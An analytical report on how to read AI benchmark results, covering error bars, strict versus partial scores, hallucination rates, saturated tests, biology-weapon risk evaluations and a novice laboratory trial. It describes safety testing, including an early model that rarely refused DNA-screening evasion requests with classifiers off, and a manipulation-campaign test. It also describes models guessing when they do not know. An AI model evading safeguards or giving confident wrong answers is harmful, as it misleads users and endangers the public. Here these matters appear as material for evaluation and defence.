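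Outside organisations ran some of the other tests, including Cursor's and the ARC-AGI puzzles. In Anthropic's run of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, Fable 5.1 met every criterion on 19.1% of the public tasks. Artificial Analysis measured 16.7% on 120 private tasks. The small sample gives the private result a standard error of over 3 points, so the two scores are reasonably consistent despite different harnesses and effort levels.

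Anthropic also discloses possible contamination in ArXivMath, a test made from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers. Anthropic used the 49 problems from June 2026, the same month in which the training data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ends. It warns that the model may have seen some of the abstracts and says it has not checked.

A check would be worthwhile because the lead is small. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.73%. Over four runs of 49 problems, that is a difference of nine correct answers out of 196, or between two and three problems per run. If Mythos 5.1 had solved three problems only because it had memorized the abstracts, it would have no lead. Anthropic has the training data and could search it for the 49 abstracts.

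Anthropic is less careful with SWE-bench Pro. Its card reports 81.2% for Fable 5.1 without mentioning OpenAI's audit, published less than two months earlier, which had judged about 30% of the public tasks broken. Buyers therefore cannot tell from the card that 81.2% is higher than a model could score by solving only the sound tasks. The omission is odd because Anthropic openly discusses faults in other benchmarks in the same card. It had experts correct 31 of the 71 problems in CritPt, a physics test. It also dropped 34 of 200 tasks from ProgramBench, in which models rebuild existing software, because the original programs failed too many of the tests.

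DeepSWE is missing from the card's summary table, and the card's separate DeepSWE entry has no scores for other models, so a reader of the card would not learn that Fable 5 and Opus 5 both did better. The entry also omits the harness and standard error, which Anthropic gives for Terminal-Bench. The summary table includes one competitor's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but has no score for it in six of the 14 rows. These gaps matter most to a company choosing between suppliers. A company deciding whether to upgrade from Fable 5 has better evidence, because Anthropic ran most tests on both versions.

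### Two error bars for Terminal-Bench 4.0

Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. Anthropic ran each task 15 times, making 990 trials, and gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for the models it tested. The usual formula reproduces the lower figure if n is the number of trials:

√(0.558 × 0.442 / 990) = 0.016, or 1.6 points

This figure is an upper limit on run-to-run error, which is how far the score would move if Anthropic ran the same 66 tasks again, 15 times each. The error would equal that limit if the model had a 55.8% chance of solving every task on each attempt. If some tasks are easy for the model and others nearly impossible, repeated runs vary less.

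A buyer usually wants to know how the model would do on different tasks of the same kind. If it always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, the repeats add nothing and n is the number of tasks:

√(0.558 × 0.442 / 66) = 0.061, or 6.1 points

The true figure for new tasks is between 1.6 and 6.1 points. If the model's chance of success were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the tasks, the figure would be about 3.8. Anthropic could calculate it exactly from the results for each task.

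The 95% confidence interval is about 53% to 59% with the smaller error and 44% to 68% with the larger. The narrower interval is the right one for checking Anthropic's result against another laboratory's run on the same tasks. A company estimating how Fable 5.1 would handle its own engineering work should plan for something closer to the wider interval, and even that applies only if its work resembles the benchmark.

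Anthropic seems to have used the two kinds of error in neighbouring entries without distinguishing them. For Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks and a similar number of trials, it gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points. It says this is about double the error for Terminal-Bench 4.0 because most of the uncertainty comes from the science tasks, two thirds of which models solve either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time. But the 1.6-point error for Terminal-Bench 4.0 could include variation between tasks only if all 66 of its tasks were equally hard for the model, which is very unlikely because they range from computational biology to formal proofs. The errors probably differ mainly because Anthropic included variation between tasks only for Terminal-Bench-Science.

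The smaller error is still useful for comparing models on these 66 tasks. Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 3.5 points, with a run-to-run error of at most 2.2 points on that difference. If the two models were equally good at the tasks, chance would produce a gap this large at most about one time in eight. This suggests Fable 5.1 is better at them, but not strongly enough to justify paying much more for it. Its 13.8-point lead over Fable 5 is far too large to be explained by run-to-run variation.

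Neither error bar accounts for mistakes in the graders. By late November, Artificial Analysis was listing Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks with updated graders. More trials would have made September's scores more precise, but would not have corrected any mistakes made by the old graders.

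## Average scores and consistent results: OSWorld 2.0, Humanity's First Exam and AA-Omniscience

A buyer cannot tell from an average score, even a precisely measured one, how often a model finishes a job without a mistake. On the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, Claude Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% of the available credit but fully completed only 41.7% of the tasks. Vellum reproduces both figures from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). The gap is wider on a legal benchmark in the June system card for Claude Fable 5, where Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the criteria on average but met every criterion on 16.91% of the tasks.

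### Partial credit and finished tasks

Suppose an AI system reviews ten contracts, and each review has to meet ten criteria. The system misses one criterion in each of nine reviews and gets the tenth entirely right. It averages 91%, but only one of its ten reviews is complete. Another system also averages 91%, but it gets nine reviews entirely right and meets only one criterion in the tenth.

*RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that learn by exploring new software, gives formulas for both OSWorld scores. For N tasks, where sᵢ is the share of credit earned on task i:

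Partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Strict score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

A reader can use the average score and the full-credit rate to calculate how much credit a model earned on the tasks it failed. Fable 5.1 earned full credit on 41.7% of the OSWorld tasks, so it must have averaged (77.9 − 41.7) / 58.3, or 62%, on the rest. The same calculation gives 90% for Mythos 5 on the legal test, so its typical failed task was nearly finished.

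XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes 108 tasks, half of which would take a skilled person more than about 1.6 hours. The original OSWorld graded tasks only as pass or fail, but the new version averages 27 checkpoints per task. To file an expenses claim in one task, the agent has to match receipts in an email account with bank charges, find the employee's details in an old report, and react to a new email that arrives while it is working. An agent that overlooks the email could still earn much of the credit, but the company would receive a faulty claim.

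If Fable 5.1 had an independent 77.9% chance of passing each of 27 equal checkpoints, it would complete about 0.1% of the tasks (0.779²⁷). It completed over 40%, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in some of the tasks.

Partial and strict scores can also rank models differently. In XLANG Lab's tests in June, GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%), but Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. Luck may explain part of that difference, which is about six tasks. Task length made a bigger difference, as the two models completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes and none of those that take over 163 minutes.

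Claude Opus 4.8 had the best strict score in June, at 20.6%. Fable 5.1 scored 41.7%, about twice that, although the August changes to the tasks may account for some of the rise.

An agent can complete a task and still do damage. XLANG Lab checked some tasks separately for side effects and found that an agent could upload a software project as instructed but also expose a secret access key stored in one of the project's files.

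### At least one success, or success every time

A strict score covers one attempt at each task. People who use a system repeatedly may need it to succeed at least once in k tries, which researchers call pass@k, or in all k tries, which they call pass^k. If every try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the formulas are:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

| Success rate per try | At least once in 4 | All 4 | All 16 | All 100 |
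|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% | 18.5% | 0.003% |
| 98% | over 99.99% | 92.2% | 72.4% | 13.3% |

With four tries, both systems almost always succeed at least once. Over 100 tries, the 98% system has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding every time, and the 90% system has almost no chance.

Repeated tries at a question are not independent when they share a cause of failure, such as ambiguous instructions, a missing file, or a kind of diagram the model always misreads. A system that always solves 90 of 100 questions and always fails the other ten has an average score of 90%. Its chance of solving a randomly chosen question at least once in four tries is also 90%, and so is its chance of solving it all four times. Real systems fall between this case and full independence. When questions differ in difficulty, formulas that assume independence therefore overstate the benefit of retrying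 the same question and understate the chance of solving it every time.

The case is different when a company gives a system 100 different invoices. If the invoices are a random mix, pᵏ gives the chance of a perfect batch, even if some invoices are much harder than others. But if they all come from one supplier with an unusual layout, failures will tend to cluster.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind has built a benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, to measure this kind of consistency. Kelly (2026) announced it on 24 November in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. It consists of questions that most people can answer, unlike the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam.

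*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions, 316 of which come with an image. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam above them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that test the same skill with different names, wording or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times without tools, and an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the answers.

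The team uses the six answers to estimate the chance that four would all be right. If c of the six are right, the estimate is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If a model gets a question right five times out of six, the estimate is 5/15, or 33%. The estimated chance of at least one right answer in four is 100%, because any four of the six include a right one. The team then multiplies the all-four estimates for the questions in a family to estimate the chance that all 16 answers are right.

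| Model | One try | At least once in 4 | All 4 | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1% | 96.4% | 91.5% | 76.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29 points behind on all 16 tries. Claude Fable 5.2, which replaced Fable 5.1 in November, scored 7.7 points higher than its predecessor on a single try and 24 points higher on all 16. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the improvements, which fits this result because visual errors made up 73% of the models' wrong answers.

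GPT-6.2 Astra scores 97.8% per try, and four tries raised its score by just 0.1 points. It almost always fails the same eleven or so questions, so asking it again rarely helps. If its tries were independent, it would get all 16 answers right only 70% of the time, and four tries would solve practically every question. Retries raise the score of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, by more than ten points.

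Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because the models got at least one of the 16 answers right in nearly every family. This is a lenient test, since a model can pass it even if it never solves three of the four questions in a family. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall in the 16-answer score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

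Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although the team had checked it for ambiguity. A company that uses a second model to check the first will therefore catch fewer errors than it would if the models' mistakes were unrelated.

Paying for more computation helps with some kinds of error. On mathematics and similar tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right in 97.5% of families at high effort, compared with 55.1% at low effort. On visual tasks, the share rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. A firm that needs a model to read diagrams would gain little from the higher setting.

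The scores probably understate how well models handle everyday requests, because the team kept only questions that at least one of its trial models got wrong. The scores also don't show that people are more reliable than models. Four people answered each original question once, without tools, and 90.8% of their answers were right. Twelve of the 18 models did better than that on single tries, although their figures include the variants. Nobody tested people on the variants or on repeated attempts.

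Google wrote the questions, generated most of the images and supplied the grader. This could have favoured Google's own models, but OpenAI's models took the top two places. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% as possibly right.

### What a model does when it does not know

Humanity's First Exam counts a refusal as a failure, just like a wrong answer. To someone with a factual question, a refusal is usually the lesser problem, because they know to look elsewhere. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, treats the two differently. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model could not answer correctly on which it guessed:

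hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra at max effort guessed 59% of the time when it did not know the answer. In late October, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at max effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Astra therefore had the highest rate of these four, although it was the most consistent model in DeepMind's test.

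The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so a more accurate model can still guess more. In an invented example, model A answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59%. Of the other 400 questions, it answers 236 wrongly and declines 164. Model B answers 500 correctly and has a rate of 11%, so it gives 55 wrong answers and declines 445. Model A is ten percentage points more accurate, but it gives over four times as many wrong answers.

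Guessing can raise accuracy because lucky guesses count as correct. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. It would look like an improvement if only correct answers were reported, but its net score, which takes wrong answers into account, was slightly lower, by an amount within the error bars.

A high hallucination rate does not always mean more wrong answers, however. If model A had answered 900 questions correctly and model B 400, A would have given 59 wrong answers and B 66. A person asking a question needs to know how often the answers a model does give are wrong. With a as the share of all questions answered correctly and h as the hallucination rate, that figure is:

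(1 − a)h / (a + (1 − a)h)

In this second example, it is 6% for A and 14% for B, even though A's hallucination rate is five times as high.

### Drafts, unattended work and one-off advice

Partial credit is a useful measure for drafts that a person checks. A lawyer may save time with a draft that meets 92% of the criteria, provided that finding the missing 8% takes less time than writing the document. Success at least once in k tries matters when the checker can easily recognize a good result. A programmer can run four versions of a repair through a reliable set of tests and keep one that passes, but four legal memos that disagree could take longer to check than one.

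Unattended work needs strict scores, because nobody is there to finish incomplete jobs. Suppose the firm with the web servers gives its agent 50 varied jobs a week and the agent completes 98% of them, failing one a week on average. If the failures are independent, the chance of a week without any is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. To raise that chance to 95%, the agent would have to complete 99.9% of jobs. To be 95% confident of such a rate, the firm would need the agent to complete about 3,000 different test jobs without a failure, and OSWorld 2.0 has only 108 tasks. It would be more practical to restrict what the agent can change and make sure that staff can undo its mistakes.

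Someone who asks a benefits office's chatbot about a deadline gets one answer and may have no way to check it. The office should look at accuracy on a single try together with the number of wrong answers and refusals, and decide how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal. In the first example above, model A gives 181 more wrong answers and 281 fewer refusals than model B per 1,000 questions. Model B is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a refusal (281 / 181). That is very likely here, since a person who gets a refusal has to make a phone call, but one who gets a wrong deadline could lose the payment.

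## Saturated tests in release decisions: biology benchmarks and a laboratory trial

A saturated test is a nuisance for a buyer choosing between suppliers, but a more serious problem for a developer testing whether a model has a dangerous skill, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A low score is a reason to think the model is safe to release. Once every new model scores high, the developer needs other evidence to judge whether a model is safe.

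### How common saturation is

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. They collected 190 benchmarks from 61 model cards and technical reports by major developers, and kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had up-to-date leaderboards. They then added benchmarks from widely cited papers and benchmarks that filled gaps, such as tests in several languages. The final set includes GSM8K, GPQA, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Humanity's Last Exam.

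Under one definition, a benchmark is saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that models seem able to reach. If the top models are bunched together at a lower level, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

To put a number on this, the team compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the noise in that gap. With s₁ and s₅ as the two scores and n as the number of questions:

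SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. The standard error of the gap is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. The team counts an index of 0.7 or more as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

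That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues divide the variance by √n instead of the usual n, which treats 500 problems as if they were about 22. They did this to stop a few very large tests from dominating the results. With the usual formula, the standard error for MATH-500 would be 0.7 points and its index 0.14, which counts as low. When they recalculated every index that way, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% kept the same label. The order is therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated, and the usual formula could only lower that share.

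The index also leaves out the second half of the definition. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although the top models score only about 79% on it. A reader could not tell from the index alone that LiveBench has stagnated.

### Which tests kept separating models

The team had expected several features to protect a test. Most of them made no clear difference.

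| Feature | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Newer test | 43% of tests under two years old were saturated, against 55% of those over five | The trend is not statistically significant |
| More questions | Less saturation | The number of questions is part of the index |
| Written by experts | Less saturation at similar ages | Crowdsourced tests are older on average |
| Several languages | Less saturation | These tests are 16 months younger on average |
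| Free-form answers | No meaningful difference from multiple choice | |
| Not built from templates | No significant difference | Only 14 tests used templates |
| Private questions | No meaningful difference | Only four tests were private |

Age and size were the most consistent predictors when the team considered all the features together. The result for size is partly circular, since having more questions lowers the index by definition. Larger tests are still useful, because they can detect smaller differences between models. The study compares tests of different ages at one moment rather than following each test over time, so it gives only indirect evidence about how fast any of them saturated.

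The paper's conclusions give the most weight to its finding on privacy, but the evidence for that finding is thin. If two of the four private tests had been saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all private tests that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%. The study found no sign that privacy helps, but it could have missed a large effect. A better argument for the same conclusion is that models can still get better at the task even when hiding the questions keeps contamination out of the scores.

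### GPT-6 Astra at the top of the scale

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" two very hard tests. It scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Neither test was saturated yet by Akhtar and colleagues' definition, because Claude Opus 5 scored only 73.2% on the first and 30.2% on the second. Both tests could still show that Astra was ahead, but they have almost no room left to measure a better model.

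The older ARC-AGI-1 is fully saturated, with five models in OpenAI's table scoring between 97.5% and 98.5%. Akhtar and colleagues had named ARC-AGI as an expert-made benchmark that remained unsaturated after long exposure, so even the most durable benchmarks may become saturated before long.

Astra's 99.9% score on private ARC-AGI-3 games depended on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The higher score came from a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. Anyone who had seen only the 62.7% score would have thought the test was far from saturated.

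ARC Prize does not consider the result proof of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. A near-perfect score shows only that Astra can do the tasks in the test. The same caution applies to tests of dangerous skills.

### What a score can rule out

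A written test is better at ruling out danger than at confirming it. A model that cannot answer difficult questions about viruses is unlikely to be much help to someone trying to make one. But making a virus takes more than answering questions, so a perfect score does not show whether a model would help.

A hypothetical example shows how a test can become less informative as models improve. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model could give dangerous help, and that 99% of models with this ability would pass a certain test. If only 10% of harmless models would pass, a fail lowers the probability of danger to 0.3%, and a pass raises it to 71%. A few generations later, 95% of harmless models pass, so a pass raises the probability only from 20% to 21%. A fail would still be reassuring, but very few models fail.

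Even a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. If ARC-AGI-3 had tested a dangerous skill, the standard harness would have hidden more than a third of what Astra could do.

Anthropic faced a saturated safety test in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The test measures whether a model can run a campaign to manipulate people online. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of an earlier version, describes a simulated social network with moderators and opponents, where one task is to discourage people from voting. Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which lacks the usual safety training, so that refusals would not hide the model's ability. It scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of concern about harmful manipulation.

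Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated. If the test was saturated, the model may be more capable than its score shows, but it may also be less dangerous, since real people could be harder to manipulate than simulated ones. The label is honest, but it means this test cannot support the release decision. A developer that sets a threshold should also decide beforehand what it will do if a test cannot show whether a model has crossed it.

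The same difficulty had already arisen with tests of how well models can do AI research. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the independent evaluation group METR, most of Anthropic's tests in this area were saturated by the time of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic based its judgment of that model's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but wrote that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and might not get the right answer for Opus 5. Staff who use a model every day can notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses, but 16 people are a small sample, and they work for the company that wants to release the model.

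Testers can sometimes replace a saturated test with a harder one. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that models had seen some of the older flaws in training, so it built a version with recent flaws, on which Astra scored 39%. Outside the benchmarks, experts found that Astra could attack well-protected browsers through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety rules. Testers can watch a model attack a computer they control, but directly testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon would be too dangerous, so developers have to use substitutes.

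### Beyond expert scores in biology

One substitute is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions, many with images, about laboratory work with viruses. Experts averaged 22.1%, and Anthropic treats a score at or above that level as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%.

The test still has room for higher scores, so it can be useful for tracking progress. But it no longer works as a threshold, because recent leading models all score far above the threshold. It also no longer ranks Anthropic's models reliably. Mythos 5 leads Opus 5 by 59% to 55% on the current version of the test, but Opus 5 led by 59% to 56% on the previous version.

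Mythos 5.1 also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long planning tasks in virology, above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80. On a test of getting past the checks that suppliers run on synthetic DNA orders, it met all the criteria for only one of ten targets, while the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern requires all ten. Anthropic finds little reassurance in this result and plans to drop the test, because the automatic grader can reject approaches that might work and accept others that would not.

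As the written tests lost their power to rule danger out, Anthropic began to apply safeguards as a precaution. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give meaningful help with weapons, and released it under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use one.
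- CB-2 concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it could take the place of the rare experts whose skills a well-funded team would otherwise need.

Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1, so it treats the model as though it has. The protections include classifiers that check requests as they arrive, limits on who can get an exemption, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. This is sensible when the test is inconclusive, but the classifiers also flag requests from scientists with no harmful purpose.

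For CB-2, Anthropic relied mostly on expert judgment. Biology experts worked with Mythos 5.1 on hypothetical scenarios and rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Their median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas and made mistakes that only users with enough expertise caught. Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model had not reached CB-2, but kept the extra biology safeguards from the previous model.

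These ratings are closer to the question than a multiple-choice test, and they can't saturate in the same way until experts start giving fours. However, they are imprecise, because chemists differed by three points on a five-point scale.

Anthropic also reported an exercise in which five teams used the model to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of teams with plant-disease specialists from those of general biologists, and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This suggests that the model can make up for missing expertise, which is what CB-2 is about. But the exercise could not measure how much the model helped, because there was no comparison group working without it.

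### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a comparison in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave everyone four hours of training in using language models. They randomly assigned 77 to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus. They received safety training but no technical guidance. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

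The AI group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block risky biology requests. The researchers chose these models for their high scores on biology benchmarks.

The trial's main outcome, registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

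The secondary results suggest a modest benefit from AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and the largest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). This second result is weaker than it looks because it excludes people who dropped out, which can upset the balance that random assignment creates. It is also one of several comparisons, and the statistical test was one-sided, so it tested only for a benefit.

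The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, they also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in that range. So AI probably helped, but the data are also compatible with no effect or a slight hindrance.

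### How large an effect the trial could have missed

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people completed the core tasks that the trial had much less power than intended. The trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

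Doubling the odds of success would raise the internet group's 6.6% success rate to 12.3%, so the trial would probably have missed an effect that nearly doubled the number of successful novices. A new trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one, to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

The lack of a significant difference is evidence against the large effect that many people had expected, but it does not show that the models made no difference. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it.

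### Two readings of the result

Written tests may overstate the risk. The models did well on biology benchmarks, yet giving them to novices did not clearly increase completed work. Hong and colleagues suggest this is partly because benchmark questions come from experts who know the technical terms and what to ask, whereas a novice may not notice that an answer is wrong. In one of the harder tasks, the models often gave incorrect information, and the AI group was no better than the other at choosing the right materials. They also suggest that some skills may be easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

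Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Someone who judges a model by its test scores is in much the same position as the participants without AI.

The other reading is that one trial of older models cannot establish an upper limit on the risk. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. The trial had low statistical power, and it measured the average effect on novices, whereas a weapon could come from one unusually able and persistent group. Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few to show how AI affects what the most capable can do. The trial also doesn't test the CB-2 threat, which concerns well-funded teams with trained scientists.

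The trial's conditions could bias the result in either direction. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, which made the work easier than a real project. But participants could not study at home, had only eight weeks, and may have been less skilled at using AI than people are now. Two in five participants in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

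The trial's most important limitation is that its models are out of date. The main ones were from the generation of Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Models from late 2026 are much stronger and may no longer make the mistakes that held participants back in the harder tasks, in which case the benefit could be much larger. If the main obstacle was manual skill, better answers would help less. The trial cannot distinguish between these possibilities because no participant used a late-2026 model.

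The trial is good evidence that a model can outscore experts on a benchmark without enabling novices to match experts in the laboratory. It is weak evidence about how much the models of 2025 helped, and it sets no upper limit on how much those of late 2026 could help. A developer could reasonably cite the trial against the claim that high test scores prove a model dangerous, but not as a reason to remove safeguards from a current model.

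### The judgments of late 2026

Anthropic has followed the same pattern since then. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats the model as having reached the lower threshold, which covers known weapons. In November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers new weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

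That doubt is reasonable. Models passed the thresholds on the written tests long ago, so another high score would not prompt new concern. The expert ratings could reveal a sudden improvement, but only if the few panelists happened to ask for the kind of help the model had become better at giving. The tests are better at confirming that a model resembles the previous one than at showing how much more capable a very different model is.

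Outside testers face some of the same limits. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent assessment of OpenAI's model before its release on 17 November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. It scored the same on a newer version that is harder to answer by a shortcut. It improved slightly on a test about human pathogens, but did worse than earlier models on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio concluded that the model showed no distinct step change in biological ability. That conclusion fits the scores, which had room to rise, but the trial with novices shows that such scores are a poor guide to practical help.

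OpenAI protects the model with separate classifiers and by training the model itself to refuse. SecureBio's most useful finding was that, with the classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests in a test of evading DNA-order checks. Earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout.

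A fault in the second layer matters because attackers may get past the classifiers, and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers. Finding this fault led to a change in the product before release, which another high virology score would probably not have done. When a developer already assumes that a model could be dangerous, tests of its safeguards are more useful than more tests of its knowledge. But safeguard tests can saturate too. A 100% refusal rate on a fixed set of requests does not show how the model would respond to someone who keeps looking for a way around its safeguards.

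SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after first getting access. The laboratory trial took eight weeks, and its results came out six months after it ended. A developer is unlikely to hold back every new model for that long. It could instead pay for a larger trial each year with the best model already on sale. Its next release decision would then at least start from recent evidence about what people can do with AI in a laboratory.

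## Medical advice: test scores against trials with the public and in clinics

The models in the virus-laboratory trial had done well on written tests but did not clearly help novices with laboratory work. Researchers have made similar comparisons in medicine, where far more people already act on a model's answers. About 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health, according to *Universal Medical Intelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with OpenAI's head of health research. Two large studies both used OpenAI's GPT-4o but got different results. Members of the public in Britain did no better with a chatbot than without one, while clinicians in Kenya made fewer errors when the model checked their notes.

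### What HealthBench grades

HealthBench is OpenAI's main test of health answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the company worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. The model writes one reply to the user's last message. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that doctors wrote a list of criteria for each conversation, such as a fact to include or jargon to avoid. Another model, GPT-4.1, checks the reply against these criteria, and the score is the share of the maximum points that the reply earns.

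OpenAI released a second test in April 2026, alongside a free product called ChatGPT for Clinicians. *HealthBench Professional* covers patient care questions, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations, and at least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), and long answers lose marks.

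Suppose a doctor asks what dose of a drug to give a patient with weak kidneys. Giving the right dose earns 10 points, advising a repeat blood test earns 5, and suggesting a second drug that would be dangerous loses 8. An answer with only the right dose scores 10 out of 15, or 67%. If the answer also suggests the dangerous drug, it scores 2 out of 15, or 13%.

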